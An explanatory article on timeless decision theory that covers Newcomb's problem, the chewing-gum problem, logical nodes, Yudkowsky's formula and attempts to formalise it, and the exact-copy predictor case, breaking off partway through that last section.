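# Timeless decision theory and predictors that model the agent's own reasoning

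## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence theorist, sketched in 2009 and set out at length in 2010. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of the abstract computation that makes her decision, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky designed the theory for situations in which a predictor, which many writers call Omega, has already forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. The predictor may run an exact copy of the agent or use only a rough model of her, and the right choice can depend on which it does.

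Decision theory asks what an agent ought to do, given what she believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the state of the world doesn't depend on how she reasons. Whether it rains, for example, has nothing to do with what she is thinking. Newcomb's problem is the standard exception.

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty otherwise. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. She knows all of this and wants only money.

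| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is accurate, nearly everyone ends up with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. The other two outcomes occur only when the predictor is wrong, and much of the dispute is about how much weight an agent should give them.

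The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960 and never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb meant it as a test of his own ideas and would have taken only box B, seeing no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick (1969) introduced the puzzle to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He remarked that almost everybody finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer is right, and that many on each side think the other side silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

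### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she should not study for her exam because, whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she did not study. Schwarz gives passing a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance otherwise. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Her mistake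 was to treat her chance of passing as fixed when it depends on whether she studies.

Everyone agrees about the student. The disagreement is over what sort of dependence counts, and there are two standard views.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, that is, how likely she would think the outcome if she learned that she had performed the act. Summing over every possible outcome o:

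EDT value of act a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she uses the probability that the outcome would come about if she were to perform the act:

CDT value of act a = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The symbol a □→ o abbreviates "if a were done, o would result". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested this substitution in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Gibbard and Harper described the evidential quantity as an act's value as news and the causal quantity as its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants.

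The formulas recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. For an agent who follows EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes only box B. If the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher EDT value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

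An agent who follows CDT reasons that her act does not affect what is already in the box. Let p be her probability that box B is full. Since p is the same whichever act she considers, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

### The case for each answer

The classic argument for two-boxing is dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Box B is either full or empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. In both cases the agent gets whatever is in box B, and her choice determines only whether she also gets the visible $1,000.

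Schwarz strengthens the argument with a story. Suppose a friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in box B, and will signal which choice would pay the agent more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows in advance what the advice will be, and that it comes from someone who has all the facts and wants the best for her. It seems strange to one-box against such advice, and no less strange if the friend does not exist.

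According to Scientific American (1974), many readers who wrote in after a magazine column on the puzzle objected that dominance reasoning is sound only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that here they are not, because box B is much more likely to be full if the agent takes it alone. The student's argument for skipping her revision was a dominance argument too. Defenders of CDT reply that hers failed for a different reason: studying causes passing, whereas taking both boxes does nothing to empty box B. That reply is fair, but dominance settles little by itself, because one must first decide whether the states must be causally or probabilistically independent of the acts, and CDT and EDT disagree about that. The story of the friend is better evidence for two-boxing, because it does not start from either requirement.

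One argument for one-boxing appeals to the predictor's track record. In the version in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000, and everyone who took only box B left with $1,000,000. The agent wants only money and is free to take only box B. It is odd to recommend two-boxing as the rational way to pursue money when two-boxers end up with a thousandth as much money as one-boxers. Yudkowsky also describes a case with higher stakes, in which the agent's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may contain one with a 95% chance. He doubts that many parents would still care whether taking only box B counted as reasonable.

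Some two-boxers reply that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. Schwarz makes the milder point that people who fly business class are on average richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket does not make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers are likewise rich because they stood in front of a full box, and any of them could have had $1,000 more by taking both. The comparison is not quite fair, because a traveller can look up her bank balance, after which her choice of seat tells her nothing further about it. The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot look inside box B before choosing, so her own choice is the best evidence she will get. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still recommend taking both boxes, since the choice does not affect what is in box B. Howard Sobel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the point, held that even if the predictor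 were certain to be right, someone who took only box B and found the million would still have done better to take both.

### Causal diagrams, surgery and screening off

CDT needs a way to work out what would happen if an agent performed an act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one, the causal diagram, which TDT also uses. A causal diagram has variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect, and a rule that gives the probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The usual example, which also appears in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), involves rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement.

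Suppose the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, which a gardener runs mostly in dry months, and each of them wets the pavement. In this invented example, half the days of the year fall in the dry season. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days, so the chance of rain on a random day is 35%. The sprinkler runs on 90% of dry-season days and 10% of wet-season days.

A passer-by who does not know the season sees the sprinkler running. She infers that this is probably the dry season, with a chance of 90%, and her probability of rain falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. If she instead switches on the sprinkler herself, she learns nothing about the season from its running, because she caused it. To represent this, she deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, sets the sprinkler to "on", and recomputes only what lies downstream. This operation is called surgery.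 The pavement is then certain to be wet, but the chance of rain stays at 35%. Seeing the sprinkler on lets her infer its cause and, from that, the cause's other effects, while switching it on affects only what is downstream.

Knowing the season screens off rain from the sprinkler. If the passer-by is sure that it is the dry season, the chance of rain is 10% whether or not she sees the sprinkler running. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated only through their common cause, the season, so the correlation disappears once she knows the season.

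In the usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind has one arrow to the prediction and another to her choice. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and the contents and the choice together determine the payoff. An agent who follows CDT performs surgery on her choice, which removes the arrow from her earlier state of mind and leaves the contents of the box unchanged. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as an observation, from which she infers her earlier state of mind and then the contents of the box.

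### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, EDT would look like the more profitable theory. Critics usually object to EDT with Solomon's problem, which Yudkowsky presents as a story about chewing gum. In the story, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Researchers find the following death rates.

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
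|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Does not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects the throat a little, with or without the gene. But most people who chew gum have the gene, so chewers die of abscesses more often overall. If, say, 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, then about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with only about 20% of abstainers. An agent who does not know whether she has the gene, and who plugs these conditional probabilities into the EDT formula, will refuse the gum. She gives up its protection to avoid bad news about her genes. An agent who follows CDT cuts the arrow from gene to chewing, sees that her chance of having the gene is the same either way, and chews. CDT gives the sensible answer here. Many authors tell the same story about smoking, with a lesion or gene that causes both the habit and the cancer.

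Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", associated with Ellery Eells. Presumably the gene makes people chew by giving them a craving. Once an agent notices the craving, it screens off the gene from the act, so whether she chews gives her no further evidence about the gene, and she may as well chew. The drawback, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, is that a version of EDT that uses this defence also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

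In ordinary causal diagrams, Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem have the same structure. Something in the agent's past influences both her act and a large prize or penalty, and the act adds only a small bonus. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and chew, or take one box and abstain. Yudkowsky wanted to take one box and chew, and he argued that the cases differ by considering commitments made in advance. A causal decision theorist would accept a chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would decline to bind herself never to chew gum, since that commitment would not change her genes.

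### Where timeless decision theory came from

Yudkowsky came to the problem by thinking about AI programs that could rewrite their own code. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he observed that such a program would rewrite itself into a one-boxer if it followed CDT and expected to face Newcomb's problem. He wanted a theory that an agent would have no reason to replace, and wrote that he had found one but that explaining it would take a small book. The name appeared as a tentative label in his July 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He outlined the theory that August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and published the long paper in 2010 through what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

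TDT has two relatives, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). UDT began with Wei Dai's August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for each possible observation. She chooses the policy that looks best before she has observed anything, then follows it whatever she observes. FDT is a restatement of TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results.

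## How timeless decision theory evaluates a choice

An agent who follows TDT chooses in much the same way as one who follows CDT. She draws a causal diagram, sets one variable by surgery, recomputes everything downstream of it, and compares the results for each option. But under TDT she sets the output of the computation that produces her physical act, rather than the act itself as under CDT. Ordinary causal diagrams have no variable for the output of a computation, so TDT needs an argument for adding one.

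### Two calculators and one product

Yudkowsky makes the argument with an example of two pocket calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has examined the two machines down to the last transistor and trusts them to work. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each answer a probability of 50%.

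She would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or $1 for one that pays $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669,168. But she would not pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen, because she knows the screens will agree. She would pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if either happens, since exactly one of them will.

An ordinary causal diagram gives the wrong values for the combined bets. It has arrows from the factory to the physical state of each calculator, and from each state to a screen. By the rules of screening off, once the observer knows the state of both machines, the two screens are independent. The chance of both events would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the $100 ticket would be worth $25. The chance of at least one would be 75%, so the $2.10 ticket would be worth about $1.58, and she should turn down free money.

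The rule works well enough for physical uncertainty. Suppose someone photocopies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and another to Venus in sealed envelopes. Opening the envelope on Mars tells you what is in the one on Venus, unless you had already read the original. Inspecting the calculators does not have the same effect as reading the letter, because the observer knows everything about the machines and still does not know what 678 times 987 is.

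To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the product, with an arrow to each screen. Such a variable, which stands for the unknown result of an abstract computation, is called a logical node. The observer can learn its value only from a physical process that tracks it, such as a calculator screen, a pencil calculation or her own mental arithmetic. Once she knows the value, the screens are independent again, apart from any faults. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat the readings as evidence about the true product and conclude that the third is probably wrong, as we would with three thermometers in one room.

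Two calculators' outputs can be correlated even if the calculators don't come from the same factory. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) imagines that Mayan engineers and Song Dynasty cartographers, who have had no contact, each build a multiplying machine and enter 758,439 and 990,452. Someone who does not know the product might give a 50% chance that its third digit is even. If she then sees an odd third digit on the Song Dynasty machine, her probability of an even one on the Mayan machine should fall to almost zero. Without a logical node, it stays at 50%. She also can't treat the two screens as a single variable, because one of the machines might carry digits incorrectly.

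Yudkowsky argues that we can assign probabilities to the result of a multiplication, even though it has only one right answer, because probability measures what a person does not know, and someone who has to bet on the product before working it out needs a number to bet with. He claims only that uncertainty about calculations follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes, and he denies that the diagram commits him to abstract products physically changing what screens display. The calculators make a good case for logical nodes, but accepting logical nodes does not require accepting TDT. A causal decision theorist can use a logical node to bet on calculators, and to predict what other people will do in Newcomb's problem, and still take both boxes herself.

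### The agent's own decision as a logical node

TDT adds a further step, in which the agent represents her own decision as the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the number one puts in. "678 × 987" is a computation, with its input already specified and exactly one output. An agent's general way of making decisions is an algorithm, and that algorithm applied to her current beliefs, wants and options is a computation. She may know which computation it is without yet knowing its output.

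In the diagram that CDT uses, surgery leaves the agent's act without any causes. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor picture of a decision. We often predict other people's decisions, such as that a starving person will accept a steak, and we could not do so if decisions had no causes. Medical researchers also account for the causes of decisions when they assign patients to treatments by coin flip, because their own choices would depend on many facts about the patients and so bias the comparison.

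A single variable for the physical act is usually enough. A logical node is needed when the same computation runs in more than one place, as it does when a predictor simulates the agent. The agent's act and the prediction are like the screens of two calculators running the same calculation. Even if she knew the complete physical state of herself and the predictor, she would still expect the prediction to match her act, whatever that act turned out to be. The node for her decision therefore has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. If the predictor only approximates her reasoning, Yudkowsky keeps the arrow to the prediction and attaches a probability of error to it.

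### The formula

Yudkowsky gave the formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In the notation used above for CDT and EDT, it is:

TDT value of act a = Σ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe) × U(o)

The agent chooses the act with the highest value. Timeless decision theory differs from causal decision theory (CDT) only in what she supposes when she evaluates an act a. She supposes "if this computation yielded a" instead of "if a were done". "Rest of universe" stands for what she knows about everything else.

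1. She draws a causal diagram that includes logical nodes, one of them for her own decision.
2. She takes as given the starting conditions of her computation, which are her beliefs, her wants and her way of reasoning.
3. For each act open to her, she sets the output of the computation to that act by surgery. She then recomputes everything downstream of the output, in every place where the computation runs.
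4. She works out the expected utility in each case and performs the act that does best.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT and TDT treat the variables differently.

| Variable | Under CDT | Under TDT |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs, wants and way of reasoning | Fixed | Fixed |
| The output of her decision computation | Not in the diagram | Set by surgery |
| Her physical act | Set by surgery | Recomputed |
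| The prediction and the contents of box B | Fixed | Recomputed |
| Her payoff | Recomputed | Recomputed |

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent sets the output to "one-box", box B is 99% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "two-box", box B is only 1% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $11,000. So she takes only box B. EDT gives the same figures, but she reached them by treating the prediction as dependent on the output of her computation, not by treating her act as evidence about her own past.

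The starting conditions matter because they let the agent cut the computation's output off from her genes and upbringing without losing information. Her genes and upbringing affect her decision by shaping the computation she runs, so once she takes that computation as given, she can learn nothing more about its output from them. CDT's surgery on the physical act does lose information, because the act is still correlated with the prediction.

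Yudkowsky illustrates the loss with a side bet. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of 100 earlier occasions, and a causal decision theorist who is still undecided puts the chance that it is full at 63%. He may press a third button, which takes both boxes and stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. He values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left box B empty, so he loses his $100. Yudkowsky concedes that a causal agent who foresees his own choice will lower his probability and decline the bet, so the example does not refute CDT. It does show that a causal agent has to know what he will choose before he can work out what his choice will bring. A TDT agent doesn't need to know her choice in advance, because her calculation already treats the contents of the box as varying with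 her output.

The formula also refers to itself, since "this computation" is the one evaluating the formula. If the agent had to predict her output by running the computation, she would have to run it again inside that run, and so on without end. Surgery avoids this regress because she assumes an output instead of deriving it. Yudkowsky and Soares address the self-reference by pointing to a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The agent's model needs a variable for her output, which she can include without knowing its value.

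### Actions worth 6 and 7

An example from Gary Drescher, the author of *Good and Real*, shows why the agent cannot simply assume an act and infer what follows. Yudkowsky discusses it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). An agent has several numbered actions, and the value of each is its number. She first considers action 7 and correctly works out that it is worth 7. Then she turns to action 6 and reasons:

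- Suppose I choose action 6.
- I always choose an action with the highest value.
- Action 7 is worth 7.
- So action 6 must be worth at least 7.

Each step is sound, but action 6 is worth 6, so she has reached a contradiction. This happened because she reasoned backwards, from her choice to the reasons she would have had for making it.

Surgery blocks the backward step from supposing that the agent picks action 6 to concluding that she must have had a good reason. She cuts the output of her computation off from everything that would normally determine it, including the fact that she picks the best action. She then sets the output to 6, follows the arrows forward, and gets 6. She does the same for 7 and gets 7, so she chooses action 7.

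Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday version, in which an agent can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she learned that she had taken the $1 bill, she might infer that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. That may be a reasonable inference about a sensible person seen taking the smaller bill, but it is a terrible reason to take it. This is why Yudkowsky built TDT on causal diagrams rather than ordinary conditional probabilities, although TDT and EDT give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

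### Why TDT chews the gum

In the chewing-gum problem, the gene may influence what the agent wants, and so which computation she runs, but the gene does not depend on what that computation returns. Her probability of having the gene is therefore the same whether she sets the output to "chew" or "don't chew".

Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. With the death rates given earlier, her risk is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% if she chews and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% if she does not. Chewing is better whatever probability she starts from, because it lowers her risk by 3 percentage points if she is sure she lacks the gene and by 10 if she is sure she has it. So she chews the gum, since her decision does not affect her genes, and takes only box B, since the predictor's forecast depends on how she decides. Gibbard and Harper thought no consistent agent could choose this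 combination.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky connects this answer to the tickle defence. The agent takes her liking for gum as given, along with her other starting conditions, so her behaviour gives her no further evidence about the gene. He says that an agent who cannot observe her own wants falls outside the theory as he formulated it. TDT still one-boxes, whereas the version of EDT with the tickle defence two-boxes. As with the calculators, full knowledge of the agent's starting state does not screen off her act from the prediction, as it does from the gene, because the act and the prediction both depend on a result that she has yet to compute.

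The 2010 paper gives a more elaborate analysis, starting with how the statistics could have arisen. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew gum as soon as the research came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore imagines that people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while carriers use some other decision procedure and chew it. A man called Louie does not know which group he is in. If he reasons that he would probably not have the gene if he avoided gum, he is imagining that his own decision changes while every other carrier, running the same computation, goes on chewing. Under TDT he supposes instead that the carriers' computation returns "avoid gum". All the carriers would then avoid it, they would all still have the gene, and 99% of them would die of abscesses instead of 89%. Avoiding gum would also no longer be evidence of lacking the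 gene, because carriers and non-carriers would both do it.

The story is contrived, and the simpler diagram gives the same answer, but the story shows a mistake that CDT and EDT can share, which is to imagine one computation returning two different results. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent facing an exact simulation imagines her own output changing while the simulation's stays the same. In the gum problem, an evidential agent may imagine her own output changing while that of everyone who reasons as she does stays the same.

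### What the theory leaves out

Yudkowsky never published a complete algorithm for TDT. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words but postpones the formal version, because he wanted to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable, roughly, if it still looks best to an agent who is certain that she will make it. The paper ends without returning to the algorithm. It also does not explain how to assign probabilities to uncertain calculations, for which Yudkowsky suggests asking a human mathematician.

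A bigger gap is that someone has to supply the diagram. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky estimates that TDT handles 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he has seen in the literature, if the diagram is correct. But he admits that he has no general way to draw one when some computations depend on others, are only loosely correlated with them, or reason about them without simulating them. A human reader can fill in the arrows for a philosopher's puzzle because the description includes what depends on what. An agent acting on its own in an unfamiliar situation would have no such description.

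CDT also needs a diagram, and Yudkowsky complains that its defenders say even less about where theirs comes from. The comparison is only partly fair, because Pearl has an account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, while Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has one for logical structure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

The diagrams may not be the right tool. They are good at representing chains of mechanisms, in which each link adds its own uncertainty, but in a chain of proofs, a statement that implies another settles it completely. Yudkowsky himself says that his way of drawing an arrow to an imperfect prediction is somewhat ad hoc and may need to be replaced.

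### Attempts to make it precise

Altair's paper is the most direct attempt to write TDT out as a procedure. The agent starts with an ordinary causal diagram, groups the variables that result from the same calculation, and gives each group a logical node as its common parent. One of these nodes represents her own decision process. She treats that node as the thing she is choosing and then proceeds exactly as a causal decision theorist would. This makes TDT's relation to CDT very clear, but assumes the agent can already recognise the groups. Altair says that deciding where to put logical nodes, and which probabilities to attach to them, is "not yet an algorithmic process".

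Other writers looked for formal versions at around the same time, including in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis*, a 2012 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Altair also mentions work on programs that read each other's source code and search for proofs about each other, but he considered it an open question whether TDT could be formalised in that setting.

FDT came with an explicit equation. Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operator that would take a logical statement and return the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They could not define one, so they used Pearl's surgery instead:

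FDT choice = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the agent's payoff, E(V | …) is its expected value, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. "do(…)" means surgery, and the variable inside it is the output of the FDT procedure when run on P, G and x. The equation is precise enough to calculate with, and it gives the $990,000 and $11,000 above. But it does not solve the problem of the diagram, because G is one of its inputs.

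Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Yudkowsky and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the central idea of performing surgery on the algorithm's output instead of the physical act. They report that no fully satisfactory formal version exists. One obstacle, described in their companion paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, is recognising an algorithm in the physical world, where another agent may run it in an unfamiliar programming language or in disguised form. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. If an opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the right diagram has arrows to the opponent's move from both the agent's algorithm and some source of randomness, and a search for copies would not produce it.

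The other obstacle is deciding, when the diagram has several logical nodes, which of the others should change if the agent changes the output of her own algorithm. An algorithm that refers directly to hers should obviously change. It is much less clear how to treat one that doesn't refer to hers but tends to give the same output, or an agent who relies on a rough model of her. Soares and Fallenstein also tried replacing the diagram with a search for formal proofs of what each act would yield, but this has its own difficulties.

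A later framework, from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), includes the decision rule in the diagram without treating it as a logical fact. It divides variables into ordinary ones, such as the agent's decision, and "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which she makes it. Newcomb's problem is one of the paper's examples. The framework distinguishes a change in what the agent does from a change in how she decides. This is useful for comparing theories, but the modeller still has to specify which other things in the world depend on the rule.

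### Supposing that a computation had a different output

Even with a perfect diagram, the theory would face an objection about what its central question means. The agent's computation can logically have only one output. If that output is "one-box", asking what would happen if it were "two-box" is like asking what would happen if 678 × 987 were 669,168. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule known as the principle of explosion. The agent could therefore assume, falsely, that her computation returns "two-box" and derive both that box B is empty and that it is full.

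People seem able to tell sensible counterpossibles from silly ones. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That claim would still seem right if someone proved the conjecture false, even though we would then be reasoning about an impossibility. But Soares and Fallenstein know of no formal method that a decision theory could use to evaluate such claims. They even doubt whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would break and with what effects.

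Yudkowsky's answer in the 2010 paper relies on the agent's ignorance. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating does not know which of her possible outputs is the real one. All but one of the worlds she imagines are impossible, but she cannot yet tell which one is possible. By contrast, an agent using causal decision theory who faces an exact simulation of herself imagines it giving a different answer from hers, which she can immediately see is impossible.

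This explains how the agent can coherently make the supposition, but not what else she should change when she makes it. The answer is also less satisfying for an agent who can foresee her own choice. Yudkowsky says that the slightest chance that further thought will change her mind is enough. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent who is almost certain that she will one-box and must still work out what would happen if she did not. It seems strange for the whole comparison to depend on her remaining doubt, which may be tiny.

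Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty of reasoning about impossible suppositions as technical, not philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, so the task cannot be hopeless. The agent also doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition. She only needs to answer questions such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure had a different output, and people handle such questions fairly well. This is a good reason to expect that workable rules of thumb exist, but it is weaker support for a theory meant to define the right choice, since a definition must specify which rules of thumb are correct.

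An agent does not avoid reasoning about an impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. Having a different procedure involves no contradiction, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the predictor has studied the one she actually uses. If she imagines herself with a new procedure and leaves the prediction unchanged, she loses the connection that made one-boxing attractive. To keep it, she must imagine that everyone who predicted her old procedure made forecasts as if it had behaved like the new one, which brings back the original impossibility.

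Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT faces the same problem. In a deterministic world, the agent's physical state and the laws of nature allow only one act, so a causal decision theorist who considers another is imagining something that could not have happened. They argue that if she can still deliberate, so can an FDT agent whose output is fixed. This rebuts the objection that nobody can "control" a computation whose output is already settled, but part of the difficulty remains. A world in which an atom violates the laws of nature can still be logically consistent, and Pearl's surgery describes it precisely, whereas a world in which a multiplication has a different answer is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their equation has shakier philosophical foundations than CDT's.

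Yudkowsky develops his argument about control using a version of Newcomb's problem from the writer Martin Gardner. Box B is now transparent and contains a large number written on paper. The agent gets $1,000,000 if the number is prime, which she cannot check, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take box B alone. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change the agent's decision either, because she will only ever make one decision. In his view, she *determines* her decision and everything that depends on it without *changing* anything from one state to another. That is a reasonable account of choice in a deterministic world, but a causal decision theorist can accept it for the agent's act and deny that it extends to a number the predictor has already chosen.

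Yudkowsky proposes an experiment to test which suppositions an agent should use. The causal decision theorist takes only box B once, out of curiosity, and finds the million, as TDT predicts, instead of the empty box she expected. He imagines her replying with a different test, in which some force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button for her and she leaves with nothing, as CDT predicts. Both predictions are correct because the experiments differ in what produces the act. In Yudkowsky's test, the agent's own reasoning produces it, as in an ordinary choice, and the predictor can foresee it. His test is therefore closer to the problem she actually faces, although she may still insist that what matters is how much her act adds once the boxes' contents are fixed.

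## The predictor runs an exact copy of the agent

The surest way to predict someone's choice is to copy them and watch what the copy does. Yudkowsky uses this method in his main illustration of TDT. Its agent, Andy, is a human mind running on a computer. A machine scanned his brain and reproduced the workings of every neuron. His thinking is deterministic, so the same Andy in the same surroundings always makes the same decision.

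At 7 a.m. the experimenters place Andy in a simulated room and immediately copy him and the room. They run the copy first. It hears a recording that says the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty, then asks it to choose between taking only box B and taking both boxes. The experimenters put $1,000,000 in the original Andy's box B if the copy takes only box B, and leave it empty if the copy takes both. Then they play the same recording to the original Andy, who chooses at 8 a.m.

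By 8 a.m. nothing Andy does can physically affect the contents of the box, and causal decision theorists rely on this fact. Yet the prediction cannot be wrong unless something like a cosmic ray disturbs the hardware. Yudkowsky uses the case to answer philosophers who think Newcomb's problem is logically impossible, since the only obstacles to setting it up are engineering ones. But according to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, simulating a human participant would take brain measurements far beyond our current ability. It may even be impossible in principle if thinking depends on quantum effects, because nobody can copy a quantum state without destroying the original. That difficulty does not arise if the agent is already a computer program.

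### Applying the rule to Andy

Yudkowsky's diagram has a variable for Andy's state at 7 a.m., with arrows to the copy's choice and to the original Andy's choice at 8 a.m. A logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation has arrows to the same two choices. The copy's choice determines the contents of box B, and those contents and the original's choice determine the payoff. The logical node is included for the same reason as in the calculator example.

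To apply TDT, Andy takes his 7 a.m. state as given, sets the logical node to each possible output in turn, and follows the arrows.

| Variable | If the computation returns "only box B" | If the computation returns "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| The copy's choice | Only box B | Both boxes |
| Box B | $1,000,000 | Empty |
| The original's choice at 8 a.m. | Only box B | Both boxes |
| The original's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

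Andy takes only box B. The copy made the same comparison earlier and got the same answer, so the box is full. Andy didn't need to use probabilities or know whether he was the original or the copy.

If Andy followed CDT instead, he would compare his options by varying only his own act at 8 a.m. and holding the copy's choice fixed. He would take both boxes, the copy would do the same, and Andy would leave with $1,000.

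In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky uses the calculator argument to answer the objection that he has simply written the answer he wants into the diagram. He also invites critics to draw a different diagram that fits the same facts. When the predictor runs an exact copy, it is hard to see what besides the logical node could connect the two choices. But this only justifies including the node, not the claim that Andy should set it instead of his physical act. To argue for that claim, Yudkowsky turns to what a causal decision theorist has to imagine.

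### Worlds that the agent can see to be impossible

Suppose a causal decision theorist named Bob watches a thousand of these games. Whenever a player takes only box B, Bob correctly expects the box to be full. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the predictor has already moved and, knowing he is a causal decision theorist, has left box B empty. He concludes that he would get nothing if he took only box B.

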